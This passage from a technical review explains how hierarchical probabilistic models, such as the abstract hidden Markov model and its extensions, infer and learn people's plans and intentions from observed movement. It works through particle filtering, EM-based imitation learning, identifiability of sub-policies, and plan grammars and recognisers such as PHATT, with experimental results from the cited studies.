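Calculating the expected value of $f$ exactly for each sample removes the second term. In the example with two histories, $f$ is 1 if the walker is bound for L and 0 otherwise. An observer who sampled both the history and the exit would get 1 or 0 from each sample, with a variance of 0.18. Sampling only the history would give 0.723 or 0.818, with a variance of 0.002. Averaging 100 independent samples drawn with the correct probabilities would give typical errors of about 0.04 and 0.005 respectively.

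### The filter step by step

Bui and colleagues sample only the state and the highest level of ending, and keep a belief chain for each sample. When a new observation arrives, the observer does the following for every sample:

1. Combine the chain's prediction of the next state with the observation, and draw a state from the result. If the chain predicts a step east and the camera reports one, the draw will probably be the cell to the east.
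2. Move up the chain from that state, drawing a policy at each level and then whether it has ended, until one has not. This gives $l_t$. The observer then discards the policies drawn on the way.
3. Multiply the weight of the sample by the probability that its chain gave to the observation before it arrived.
4. Update the chain exactly, as if the sampled state and $l_t$ were the true ones.

The estimated probability of a policy is the weighted average of its probabilities in all the chains. If $C^{(i)}$ is the chain of sample $i$ and $\tilde w^{(i)}$ its weight, with the weights adding up to one, then

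$$\Pr(\pi^k_{t+1} \mid o_0, \ldots, o_t) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde w^{(i)}\, C^{(i)}_{t+1}(\pi^k_{t+1})$$

Using the observation before drawing the state avoids wasting samples on cells that the camera reading makes unlikely. Step 2 is needed because the sampled variables are not Markovian on their own, since the next cell depends on the policies and the sample contains only their probabilities. Bui and colleagues note that earlier work on Rao-Blackwellised filters mainly dealt with the easier case in which the sampled variables can be drawn without reference to the others.

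A state can have several components, such as the walker's position and whether the lights are on. These components may be independent once the action is known but not before, so a single table covering all of them could grow exponentially with their number. The observer can avoid building this table by sampling the action first and then the state given that action. If the components are fully independent given the action and the observer measures each one separately, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to their number.

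With $N$ samples, updating all the chains takes time proportional to $N$ on average. Computing the policy probabilities requires going through every chain, so a time step that includes this takes on the order of $NK$ time. A plain particle filter also takes on the order of $NK$ time, but it has to sample a policy at each of the $K$ levels, and sampling becomes less accurate as the number of variables increases. The Rao-Blackwellised filter samples two variables however tall the hierarchy is, so Bui and colleagues conclude that its sampling error does not depend on $K$. Their argument is theoretical, since they did not vary the height in their experiments, both of which used hierarchies with three levels above the actions.

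### How much the sampling improved

In the first experiment, Bui and colleagues generated a walker's path through the simulated eight-room building, using policies with hand-set probabilities. They added camera errors that could move the observed position to any of the eight neighbouring cells. They ran a plain particle filter and the Rao-Blackwellised one 50 times each for different numbers of samples. Both filters used resampling and took account of the observation before drawing a state. They measured error as the standard deviation, over the 50 runs, of the estimated probabilities of the four exits.

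For both filters, the error was close to a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. The constant was about 0.26 for plain sampling and 0.055 for the Rao-Blackwellised filter, so with 100 samples the errors would be about 0.026 and 0.0055. Plain sampling would need about 22 times as many samples to match the Rao-Blackwellised filter's error.

This overstates the practical advantage, because updating a chain takes time. Bui and colleagues therefore multiplied the squared error by the computing time per update, which gives a measure that hardly depends on the number of samples. It was 0.0018 for plain sampling and 0.000235 for the Rao-Blackwellised filter, so the Rao-Blackwellised filter could reach the same accuracy in about an eighth of the time.

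The second experiment used six fixed cameras that covered most of a corridor, a computer laboratory and two offices. People entered and left at either end of the corridor. The cameras recorded positions about twice a second, with errors from noisy images and objects that blocked the view. The system divided the floor into cells and grouped the cells into seven regions: the corridor, the two offices, the areas around two servers and a printer, and the rest of the laboratory.

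The hierarchy again had three levels of policies, and the middle level had separate policies for the laboratory and for the space outside it:

| Level | Where the policies apply | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whole area | Leave by the left end of the corridor, or by the right end |
| 2 | Corridor and offices | Leave by the left end, by the right end, or through the laboratory door |
| 2 | Laboratory | One policy for the typical behaviour of a laboratory user |
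| 1 | One of the 7 regions | Head for a particular place, use a machine, pass through, or walk around |

On these data, the combined measure of error and time was about 0.06 for plain sampling and 0.011 for the Rao-Blackwellised filter, about a fivefold improvement. The whole system ran in real time on two ordinary computers of the period.

The output for one person shows that evidence at one level doesn't always help identify the policy at another. The probability that he would leave by the left end of the corridor rose as he walked towards it. He then went into the laboratory, and the probability stayed almost constant from time step 50 until he came out at about step 310. The whole laboratory had only one policy, so nothing he did inside could indicate which end of the corridor he would use. The probability fell when he came out and turned right into an office, then rose towards 1 once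 he left the office and turned left.

At a lower level of the hierarchy, the system had to determine whether the same person was using a server or only walking past it. The system initially gave both policies equal probability, and "using the server" became more likely as he stayed in the same place. For a second person, the system identified the policy as walking around the laboratory rather than heading for a particular place.

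The eightfold and fivefold gains reflect how much the answers varied when the filter processed the same observations again with new random samples, not how often the system recognised the right policy. A program that always gave each exit a probability of 0.25 would have no variation but would be useless. The office examples are encouraging, but they come from two people, and Bui and colleagues gave no recognition rate.

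### Checking the answers

An approximate filter can give a wrong answer because its estimate is far from what the model implies, or because the model is wrong about the agent. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems* (Saria and Mahadevan, 2004) includes a small check for the first kind of error and extends the AHMM to several agents that work together. In its model, the agents share upper-level policies, such as passing a ball between two football players, and each agent has its own lower-level policies.

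Theorem 1 still holds in this model, but the belief chain becomes a tree with a branch for each agent. The time an update takes depends on when a shared policy ends. If the policy ends only when all the agents sharing it have finished, as a pass does when both players have done their parts, the time is proportional to the number of agents, n. If it ends as soon as any one of them finishes, as when two players chase a loose ball and both stop once either has it, the time grows slightly faster, in proportion to n log n.

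Saria and Mahadevan simulated two agents in a laboratory with two doors and compared the filter with exact inference. With 500 samples, the filter's probabilities were similar to the exact ones on two short paths. In one, the agents left by opposite doors, and in the other, a knock at the door was followed by a ringing telephone. These results support the filter as an approximation, but they cannot show whether the model fits real people, because the model's probabilities were set by hand and the paths were simulated.

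In *Learning Hierarchical Models of Activity*, Osentoski, Manfredi and Mahadevan measured recognition on real movements. They used laser range finders on robots to record people walking through a laboratory and the entrance area of a university building, and added another group's recordings from a home. The task was to identify which of several known routes a person had taken. They learned the model's probabilities from other recordings of the same routes, either labelled with the route's name or unlabelled. They compared an AHMM that had one level of policies with one that had two.

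| | Laboratory | Entrance area | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of routes | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Guessing at random | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| One level, unlabelled | 61% | 75% | 58% |
| Two levels, unlabelled | 83% | 75% | 61% |
| One level, labelled | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Two levels, labelled | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second level helped most in the laboratory, where the routes overlapped for most of their length. However, the test sets were small. The improvement from 61% to 83% in the laboratory was four recordings out of 18, and the improvement in the home was one out of 33. With labels, the second level could hardly improve the results. Osentoski and colleagues used exact inference throughout, so their results are evidence about the model and not about the particle filter.

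Nguyen's *Learning and Detecting Activities from Movement Trajectories* uses a hierarchical hidden Markov model in which different activities can share the same parts. It combines this with a Rao-Blackwellised filter that takes constant time for each new observation. In a real environment, the model recognised activities more accurately than both a model with no hierarchy and a hierarchical model that kept a separate copy of each shared part.

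The clearest figures on recognition while a person is still moving come from *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines* (Liao, Fox and Kautz, 2004). One person carried a GPS receiver for 60 days. Liao and colleagues trained a model based on the AHMM on the first 30 days and tested it on the other 30. The model's top level is the person's goal, such as home or work. The next is a section of the trip, such as a bus ride between two particular stops, and the lowest is the person's position and speed on a street map. For each sample, the filter calculates the probabilities of goals and trip sections exactly and tracks position and speed with a Gaussian approximation.

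A simpler model, used for comparison, predicted the next goal only from the current and previous ones. It was right 69% of the time and could not change its prediction during the trip. The hierarchical model was right 66% of the time at the start of a trip, 75% after a quarter of it, 82% at the halfway point and 98% after three quarters. It did slightly worse at the start because it used only the current goal to predict the next one at that point. After that, it could also use the route as evidence.

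The figures cover one person and exclude trips to goals that did not appear in the first 30 days, so they show how well the model chose among familiar goals. Like Osentoski and colleagues' figures, they measure accuracy only at the top level, so neither study shows how often the observer was right about the sub-policies.

Accuracy also depends on whether the agent fits the model's assumptions. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, use the same kind of filter to infer where a moving agent is going. They assume that the agent steers by a controller of a known form that reliably brings it close to its goal, which lets them calculate part of the problem exactly. In their experiments, the filter quickly and accurately found the goals of agents that met this assumption.

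Liao and colleagues ran two filters side by side to detect when a person departed from their usual routine. One filter used the learned model, and the other used a general model of travel that did not include this person's habits. The researchers then compared how well each predicted the GPS readings. They did not add an "unknown goal" to the learned model because any place in the city could be that goal, and the filter would have needed a huge number of samples to track all the possibilities. In one test, the person took the usual bus home but stayed on past the usual stop. After the missed stop, the probability of the learned model fell quickly and that of the general model rose.

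## How the policies are learned from recorded behaviour

An observer can estimate the policies' probabilities from recordings of past behaviour instead of setting them by hand, which requires knowing in advance how people behave. Estimating them is easy if somebody has labelled the sub-policy behind each recorded step, and much harder if the recordings contain only states and actions. The harder task is called hierarchical imitation learning because most researchers who work on it want a robot or program to copy the behaviour, but an observer can also use the learned policies for recognition.

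With labels, the observer can estimate each probability by counting. If people bound for exit L crossed the hall 50 times and selected the sub-policy "west" 40 times, the estimated selection probability is 40/50, or 0.8. If they took 300 steps under "west" and 270 of these went west, the estimated action probability is 0.9. If they could have stopped reading a noticeboard after any of 200 time steps and did so after 20 of them, the estimated stopping probability is 0.1. In practice, the observer keeps separate counts for each cell and usually adds a small number to every count so that an action nobody has yet taken does not get a probability of zero.

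### One round without labels

Without labels, the observer needs the probabilities to infer the sub-policies, but needs the sub-policies to estimate the probabilities by counting. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to work out how likely each sub-policy was at each step. It then re-estimates the probabilities by counting with these likelihoods as weights, and repeats both calculations.

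For example, a recording shows a walker taking three steps west and then three steps east. The observer assumes two sub-policies, "west" and "east", and initially guesses that the walker selects each with probability 0.5. Under either sub-policy, each step goes in the named direction with probability 0.8, and the sub-policy stops after any step with probability 0.2. For simplicity, these probabilities are the same in every cell.

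The observer goes through the recording twice. The forward pass computes $F_t(\pi)$, the probability of everything up to step $t$ with sub-policy $\pi$ running. The backward pass computes $G_t(\pi)$, the probability of everything after step $t$ if $\pi$ was running then. The probability that $\pi$ was running at step $t$, given the whole recording, is

$$u_t(\pi) = \frac{F_t(\pi)\,G_t(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'} F_t(\pi')\,G_t(\pi')}$$

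The same two passes give $e_t(\pi)$, the probability that $\pi$ was running at step $t$ and then ended, and $v_t(\pi)$, the probability that the walker newly selected $\pi$ at step $t$.

| Step | Recorded action | Probability of "west" | Probability that a sub-policy ended after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 2 | West | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 3 | West | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 4 | East | 0.24 | 0.23 |
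| 5 | East | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 6 | East | 0.10 | – |

An observer following the walker live would have given "west" a probability of 0.95 after the third step. Given the whole recording, that probability falls to 0.76, because the later steps east make it more plausible that the walker had already changed sub-policy.

The observer now refits the probabilities:

$$\sigma_\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a} u_t(\pi)}{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} u_t(\pi)} \qquad \beta_\pi(s) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_{t+1}=s} e_t(\pi)}{\sum_{t:\,s_{t+1}=s} u_t(\pi)}$$

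$$\sigma_{\pi^*}(s,\pi) = \frac{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s} v_t(\pi)}{\sum_{t:\,s_t=s}\sum_{\pi'} v_t(\pi')}$$

If the recording had labels, every weight would be 0 or 1, and these formulas would reduce to counting. In the example, "west" has a total weight of 3 steps, of which 2.55 went west, so its probability of a step west rises from 0.8 to 0.85. By symmetry, the probability of a step east under "east" rises by the same amount. The stopping probability rises to 0.38 for "west" and falls to 0.14 for "east", since the recording probably contains the end of "west" but breaks off while "east" is still running. The selection probabilities stay at 0.5.

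After this one round, the recording is about 1.8 times as probable as it was under the starting guess. Further rounds never make it less probable, but they may end at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall. The sub-policies also have to differ in the starting guess, because if they began identical, every weight would be 0.5 and they would stay identical.

### Learning with more levels

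Researchers can fit the hierarchical hidden Markov model in the same way, and Osentoski and colleagues fitted the AHMMs in their route experiments this way. Computing the weights exactly is difficult because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels. In *A Variational Learning Algorithm for the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, Johns and Mahadevan (2005) found that the largest group of variables that exact inference must treat jointly grows steadily as levels are added.

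The variational method gives every hidden variable its own probability, as if all of them were independent. It then adjusts these probabilities in turn, each based on its neighbours, until their product is as close as possible to the true joint distribution. This usually took fewer than 15 passes, and the time for each pass is proportional to the number of levels. Separate probabilities cannot express connections between variables. For example, they can record that exit L and the sub-policy "west" are both likely, but not that the two go together, which is the kind of information a belief chain keeps.

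Johns and Mahadevan compared the two methods on the laboratory and entrance-area recordings and on 15 simulated airline routes. For AHMMs with two levels of policies, a round of learning took the approximate method 8 seconds in the laboratory, 71 in the entrance area and 934 for the airlines, while the exact method took 18, 284 and 2,443. Without labels, the exact method always fitted the data better. When the researchers labelled the routes, the two methods' recognition results differed by only one misclassified recording, in the entrance area. They did not test more than two levels, so the advantage for taller hierarchies is inferred from the calculated amount of computation.

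In the airline data, learning without labels also identified a stretch shared by two routes, although this overlap was not specified in advance. A model with one level of policies assigned the flights from Chicago to Portland and from Houston to Seattle to different policies at first, then assigned both to a third policy where their routes merged.

### Neural networks and imperfect demonstrators

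A table of probabilities is impractical when the state is a camera image, and a neural network has no simple formula for its best refit. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, therefore replaced the complete refit with a small adjustment of the networks in the direction that makes the recordings more probable. Their method, Discovery of Deep Options (DDO), uses the same weights as EM and a model that they trace back to the AHMM. They also show that the probabilities of an action's effects cancel out of the weights, so an observer who sees states and actions does not need to know how likely a step is to fail.

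DDO learns a hierarchy from the bottom up. While fitting the lowest sub-policies, it can assume that the level above selects all of them equally often. It then treats the finished sub-policies as extra actions and repeats the procedure one level higher. In a simulated building with four rooms, DDO first learned two sub-policies for moving between the upper and lower rooms and two for moving from side to side. At the next level, it combined these into four sub-policies, each leading to a particular room.

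Fox and colleagues state that the demonstrations "need not be given by an optimal agent". The demonstrator can be a novice or a partly trained program, as long as the recordings show which actions it prefers in each state. But when the researchers replaced some of a demonstrator's actions with random ones, they needed many more recordings to learn equally useful sub-policies.

The test of DDO on human behaviour used recordings of eight surgeons of varying skill operating a surgical robot in three training exercises. Experts had marked where one activity ended and the next began. Of the boundaries that DDO placed, 72% had exactly one expert mark within a window of 300 milliseconds, compared with 14% for random guessing. This is good evidence that DDO found real structure in imperfect behaviour. However, the measure does not count expert marks that DDO missed, and a boundary in the right place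 does not show that the sub-policies on either side match the surgeon's intentions.

### When learning recovers the true probabilities

Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, proved the first guarantee for learning a hierarchy from states and actions alone. Let $\theta^*$ stand for all the agent's true probabilities, and $\theta^{(n)}$ for the estimates after $n$ rounds. With high probability, every round satisfies

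$$\lVert \theta^{(n)} - \theta^* \rVert \;\le\; \kappa^n \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}$$

The first term is the error left over from the starting guess, and each round multiplies it by $\kappa$. The second term comes from the limited length of the recording, and a long enough recording can make it as small as desired. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, ten rounds reduce the initial error about a thousandfold, and the second term adds at most 0.02.

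The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The agent really does follow a two-level hierarchy of the assumed form, and the observer knows the number of sub-policies.
- Every choice has a probability above zero, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters.
- While a sub-policy continues, there is a small chance, known to the observer, that a randomly chosen one replaces it. Zhang and Paschalidis added this to the model to simplify the proof.
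- The recording begins after the agent's behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern.
- The function that each round maximises has a single, sharply curved peak, the starting guess is close enough to the truth, and $\kappa$ is below 1.

None of these conditions refers to a reward or requires good decisions. In the example accompanying the proof, the "expert" moves towards its current target with a probability of only 0.7. The last condition is the most demanding, and Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that $\kappa$ is hard to check in practice. They could not verify it even for their example, which has four states, two sub-policies and three unknown probabilities. The average error in this example fell quickly at first, as the theory predicts, and was smaller for longer recordings. After about 300 rounds it rose slightly, because some runs had settled on poor solutions.

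EM rereads the entire recording in every round. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, developed a version that keeps running averages of the weighted counts, updates them after each new step and then discards that step. They gave both versions the same training time on four standard control tasks. The online version did better in a grid world, where the recording was long compared with the number of situations the agent had visited, and about equally well in the other three. They measured how well the learned policies performed the tasks, but not whether those policies matched the demonstrator's sub-policies.

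### How many sub-policies

In all these methods, someone must choose the number of sub-policies. Fox and colleagues chose it by checking how well a reinforcement learning agent performed with the learned sub-policies, so a reward influenced the hierarchy even though the learning method does not use one.

Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery*, infer the number of sub-policies from the recordings. Their prior allows infinitely many sub-policies but gives most of them a low probability of being selected. It assigns these probabilities by stick-breaking, in which the first sub-policy gets a random fraction of the total, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. If every fraction were one half, the probabilities would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

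A computer cannot store infinitely many policies, so the method starts with a few and checks at intervals how much of the recording each one explains best. It adds another only if all the existing ones are in regular use. The selection probabilities do not depend on the state, which makes the method simpler but less suitable for an agent that chooses its sub-policy according to the state.

Villecroze and colleagues tested the rule for adding sub-policies on a task where they knew how many were needed. An agent sees a message and has to repeat it four steps later, when the message is no longer visible. No policy that depends only on the current state can do this, so the agent needs one sub-policy for each possible message. The method generally found that number plus one spare, as the rule implies. It did much worse on this task without an extra term that favours using all sub-policies equally.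 On most of the Atari video games they tried, the inferred number worked about as well as the best number found by trial and error.

These results show that the method finds enough sub-policies to reproduce the actions. A person may have more intentions than there are sub-policies if two intentions lead to the same behaviour, or fewer if one intention requires several distinct routines.

### Recognising intentions with the learned policies

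Most of the studies so far judged learned hierarchies by how well they perform a task. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) also measured how often a learned model correctly identifies the agent's current intention, which an observer needs to know. In this model, the agent chooses an intention at every step based on the state and its previous intention, then chooses an action based on the state and the new intention. The model has no separate stopping probability, because the agent continues an intention by choosing it again.

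IDIL repeatedly finds the most probable sequence of intentions for each recording, then adjusts the action policy and the policy for choosing intentions. The learner also acts in a simulation of the task, and the adjustments aim to make it visit each combination of state, action and intention as often as the recorded agent did. This addresses a known weakness of methods that only copy individual choices, where one small mistake takes the learner into an unfamiliar state and leads to further mistakes.

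For the recognition tests, Seo and Unhelkar supplied the true intentions for 20% of the training recordings. The table gives the fraction of time steps at which each method identified the intention correctly. Option-GAIL is an earlier method for learning hierarchies.

| Task | Guessing | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting 3 landmarks in any order (simulated agent) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
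| Visiting 5 landmarks in any order (simulated agent) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Moving boxes to a truck (simulated agent) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Moving boxes to a truck with a robot teammate (people) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The last row matters most because it comes from 66 recordings of real people, 22 of which the researchers held out for testing. An accuracy of 0.60 is three times the rate of guessing, but the model misjudged the person's intention at two in five steps. The task also had a short, known list of possible intentions, which IDIL requires.

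Seo and Unhelkar (2025) later modelled teams in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, giving each member a separate hierarchy. Members see only part of their surroundings, so two may go to the same job and leave another undone. The method, Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL), infers each member's sub-tasks separately, so it can handle recordings in which teams divided the work differently or badly.

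When 20% of the recordings of simulated two-member teams were labelled, DTIL identified the current sub-task at 57% to 78% of time steps, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. On the box-moving task, an older method based on tables of probabilities was right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for DTIL, but it failed completely when it had to perform the task itself. An observer does not have to act, so it can use a model that recognises sub-tasks well but imitates poorly. Seo and Unhelkar used neural networks because the tables do not scale to large or continuous state spaces.

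### Where a reward comes back in

EM, the variational method, DDO, the online version and the nonparametric method all learn by making the recorded behaviour more probable. None uses a reward for learning, although several of the studies used one afterwards to test the results.

Option-GAIL reintroduces a reward function through adversarial training. One network learns to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the learner's own, and the learner is rewarded for behaviour that this network classifies as recorded. The reward measures how closely the learner resembles the agent, not what the agent wanted, but the learner still obtains its policy by maximising it. Such training is often unstable, which is a reason Seo and Unhelkar give for avoiding it.

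IDIL and DTIL fall in between. They need no reward as input and do not train adversarially, but they fit their policies with IQ-Learn, which assigns a value to each action and makes higher-valued actions more likely. These values imply a reward, and Seo and Unhelkar say that DTIL in effect learns one for each level of the hierarchy. The agent need not have been optimal for the task, since the values are fitted to whatever it did. A model without even an implied reward requires a method that only fits probabilities. Other researchers deliberately learn a reward for each level, a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

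### Several hierarchies can fit the same behaviour

Suppose a walker in one cell steps west with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3, independently each time. A single sub-policy that never stops can describe this behaviour. So can two sub-policies that each stop after one step, one always stepping west and the other always stepping east, if the walker selects them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Every possible recording is equally probable under both descriptions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Fox and colleagues point out that any policy that depends only on the current state can be described in these two extreme ways.

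When an agent's behaviour depends on more than its current state, recordings can rule out both a single sub-policy and sub-policies that each last only one step. A walker who crosses the centre of a room eastwards on Monday and northwards on Tuesday, depending on where they came in, must be following at least two sub-policies that last for several steps. Even then, more than one division into sub-policies can fit the recordings. One sub-policy for walking past the noticeboard to the door gives the same paths as a sub-policy that ends at the noticeboard and is always followed by a second that continues to the door.

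The sub-policies that DDO learns can therefore depend on the starting guess. Fox and colleagues ran DDO on the movements of a walker in a building with two rooms and obtained one sub-policy for going from the left room to the right and another for going back. When they chose the starting guess by first grouping similar states and actions, they instead obtained one for going from either room to the centre and another for going from the centre into a room. Both pairs describe the same journeys, but an observer would conclude from the first pair that a walker leaving a room was trying to reach the other room, and from the second that it was trying to reach the centre.

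A learned sub-policy is a recurring pattern in the behaviour, and connecting it with something the agent intends requires further information. Predicting or copying the behaviour well is not enough to establish that connection. In the box-moving task with people, a method without any intentions performed as well as the people did.

Labels are the most direct source of that information. They rule out divisions of the behaviour that are inconsistent with them, and they give names to sub-policies that would otherwise only have numbers. Seo and Unhelkar needed some labels to score their models, because nothing else connects "intention 2" with "going to the red landmark". Labels also improved the learned behaviour. In the task with five landmarks, IDIL's average score rose from 27.9 to 32.8 when a fifth of the recordings were labelled, while the demonstrator scored 40.1. But labelling intentions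 takes a lot of work, since no sensor can measure them. If the labels come from an onlooker, as in the surgical recordings, the model learns the onlooker's division of the behaviour, which may not be the agent's.

Without labels, the designer has to specify which of the possible divisions to prefer. Villecroze and colleagues extend a method that assumes a typical length for each segment. Giammarino and Paschalidis add terms that favour sub-policies that are used about equally often, are each used in particular states, and differ in their actions. Such preferences can produce tidy sub-policies, but the preference for equal use does not fit a person who does one thing nearly all day.

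Limiting how often the agent can switch sub-policies has a particularly strong effect. In the recording of three steps west and three steps east, the starting guess had a stopping probability of 0.2, which gave a 0.86 probability that the walker changed sub-policy at some point. Lowering the stopping probability to 0.01, with everything else unchanged, would reduce the probability of a change to 0.21. The observer would then probably conclude that the walker had followed one sub-policy throughout and taken three steps in the less likely direction.

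The designer can also limit where the agent can switch policies. In the building used by Bui and colleagues, room-level policies end only at a room's boundary. If the observer also sees the walker's cell, learning only has to determine which policy was running in each room. The designer has already defined these policies as ways of crossing a room, so only the probabilities are learned from the recordings.

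## Plans with a fixed order, memory or several goals at once

Bui and colleagues describe two restrictions of the AHMM. Only one top-level policy runs at a time, so the model cannot describe someone who alternates between two unfinished plans. A policy also chooses its next sub-policy from the current state alone, so if the state covers only the outside world, the agent ignores what it did or saw earlier.

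The lack of memory causes errors even in a simple task such as making tea. Suppose an office worker walks to the kitchen by the north or the south corridor, makes one cup of tea and returns to their desk by the same route. The state is the worker's position. At the kitchen counter, the policy "fetch tea" selects either "make tea" or "go back". The worker's position is the same before and after making the tea, so the policy selects "make tea" with the same probability $p$ each time. The probability of exactly one cup is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is never above 0.25. The model also mispredicts the return trip. If the worker uses each corridor half the time, the model predicts that half of all round trips go out by one corridor and back by the other, although the worker always returns by the same one.

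The designer can fix this by adding to the state whether the worker has made the tea and which corridor they took. That makes four copies of every cell, and ten such yes-or-no facts would make 1,024. A separate "fetch tea" policy for each corridor would fix the route without enlarging the state, but it would not fix the number of cups.

### Policies with a memory

Bui removed this restriction in *A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (2003). His abstract hidden Markov memory model (AHMEM) gives a policy an internal memory $m$, which changes according to fixed probabilities as the policy runs. The choice of the next sub-policy can then depend on the memory as well as the state:

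$$\Pr(\text{next sub-policy is } \pi) = \sigma_{\pi^*}(s, m, \pi)$$

For the tea, the memory stores the corridor and whether the tea is ready. At the counter, the policy selects "make tea" if the memory is "north, no tea". Once the tea is ready, the memory changes to "north, tea made" and the policy selects the north corridor. Every round trip is now correct, and the tables for the policies that cross each room stay the same. However, the observer has to infer one more hidden variable for every policy with a memory. Bui again used a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter for this.

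### Plans as sentences, plans as machines

A simple form of memory is a bookmark in a list of steps. The probabilistic state-dependent grammars of Pynadath and Wellman work this way, treating actions as words and plans as phrases. Each rule replaces a plan with a sequence of sub-plans or actions, and the probability of using the rule depends on the state. As Bui and colleagues show, the AHMM allows only two kinds of rule:

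| Rule | What the agent does | AHMM | State-dependent grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y\,X$ | Runs $Y$, then chooses again under $X$ | Yes | Yes |
| $X \to \emptyset$ | Stops $X$ | Yes | Yes |
| $X \to Y_1 \ldots Y_m\,X$ | Runs $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ in order, then chooses again under $X$ | Only if $m = 1$ | Yes |

To describe the worker's trip, a grammar needs one rule for each corridor, such as "go by the north corridor, make tea, return by the north corridor". The AHMM can represent the trip in the same way if the designer adds a counter that tracks the current step and compound policies, which run a list of sub-policies in order regardless of the state.

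Such a list works only if each sub-policy ends in a state where the next one can start. If the worker wanders out of the kitchen before reaching the kettle, the sequence cannot continue, because "make tea" does not apply in the corridor. An ordinary abstract policy would select a way back to the kitchen, so fixing the order makes the AHMM less tolerant of failure.

The designer can recover some of this tolerance by writing rules for waiting and giving up. In Pynadath and Wellman's grammar for motorway driving, a move to the left lane has two parts, starting the move and carrying it out. While the gap is unsafe, the first part mostly expands into "stay in lane, then try starting again". If the driver no longer wants to change lanes, for example because the slow car ahead has moved away, both parts usually expand into "stay in lane". The manoeuvre then ends within two steps, and the driver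 can choose another.

The full driving grammar has 14 plans, 7 actions, 40 rules and 15 state features. Three of the features describe the driver: preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. They represent preferences without a reward function. For example, an aggressive driver has a higher probability of overtaking. The rules also allow a small probability of overtaking at the intended exit, to account for drivers who fail to notice it.

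Because the state is explicit, the grammar stays small. An ordinary probabilistic grammar that gives the same probabilities might be larger by a factor of $|Q|^{m+1}$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $m$ the length of the longest rule. With 100 states and rules of two symbols, it might be a million times larger. However, the sub-plans in a rule must have a fixed order, so a plan with five steps that the agent can take in any order needs 120 rules. The memory also lasts only as long as one rule, because the agent chooses the next rule from the current state.

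Recognition is also harder than in the AHMM. Pynadath and Wellman's exact method applies when the observer can see the states, and for hidden states they suggest summing over all the possibilities. Bui and colleagues expect the computation required by the exact method to grow exponentially with the number of levels.

Hierarchical abstract machines, which Parr and Russell introduced for planning in 1997, are more flexible than lists. Each policy is a small machine with its own internal states, such as "walking out", "making tea" and "walking back". It can branch, loop and call lower-level machines. An AHMM policy is a machine that calls one lower-level policy and then returns to its starting state.

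In principle an AHMM can represent any such hierarchy of machines, but its state must then include the internal state of every machine currently running. If each machine has ten internal states, three nested machines require 1,000 copies of every cell, and five require 100,000. Bui and colleagues therefore advise against converting the machines this way and suggest giving each machine's internal state its own variable in the network. The AHMEM later represented its memories in a similar way.

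### Several agents with one shared plan

The AHMM for teams by Saria and Mahadevan also lets several policies run at once, one for each agent. Each agent's choices depend on the states of all the agents at the level where they coordinate and above, but only on its own state below that level.

The lowest shared policy needs a probability for every combination of individual policies, and three agents with ten policies each have 1,000 combinations. The designer therefore has to choose the level of coordination carefully. For example, two footballers can share a policy for making a pass, but not one for their leg movements.

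This extension does not cover one person with two goals. Every agent in the team acts at every time step, while a single person has to divide their steps between the two plans. The team as a whole also has only one top-level policy.

### Building every explanation

Goldman and colleagues' 1999 model could represent interleaved plans and plans whose steps have no fixed order, but Bui and colleagues note that it came without an analysis of the computation required. Geib and Goldman later built a working recogniser based on the idea, called PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker). Its plan library consists of rules like those of a grammar, except that each rule lists which steps must come before which others. Steps with no listed order between them can come in any order, so a plan with five unordered steps needs one rule instead of 120.

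Each of PHATT's hypotheses, called an explanation, is a set of plans that together account for all the actions so far. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) describes how PHATT updates them. When a new action arrives, PHATT looks for every way to fit it into each explanation, either as a next step of a plan already under way or as the start of a new one. It makes a separate copy of the explanation for each way, and drops the explanation if there is none.

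Each explanation then gets a weight. In the form given by Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, the weight of explanation $e$ for the actions $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ is

$$\Pr(e, o) = \prod_{g \in e} \Pr(g) \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(r_i)\,\frac{1}{m_i}$$

Here $\Pr(g)$ is the prior probability of each goal in the explanation, $\Pr(r_i)$ is the probability of the rule used to fit action $i$ into the explanation, and $m_i$ is the number of actions the agent could have taken at that point. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the explanations that contain it, divided by the total weight of all explanations.

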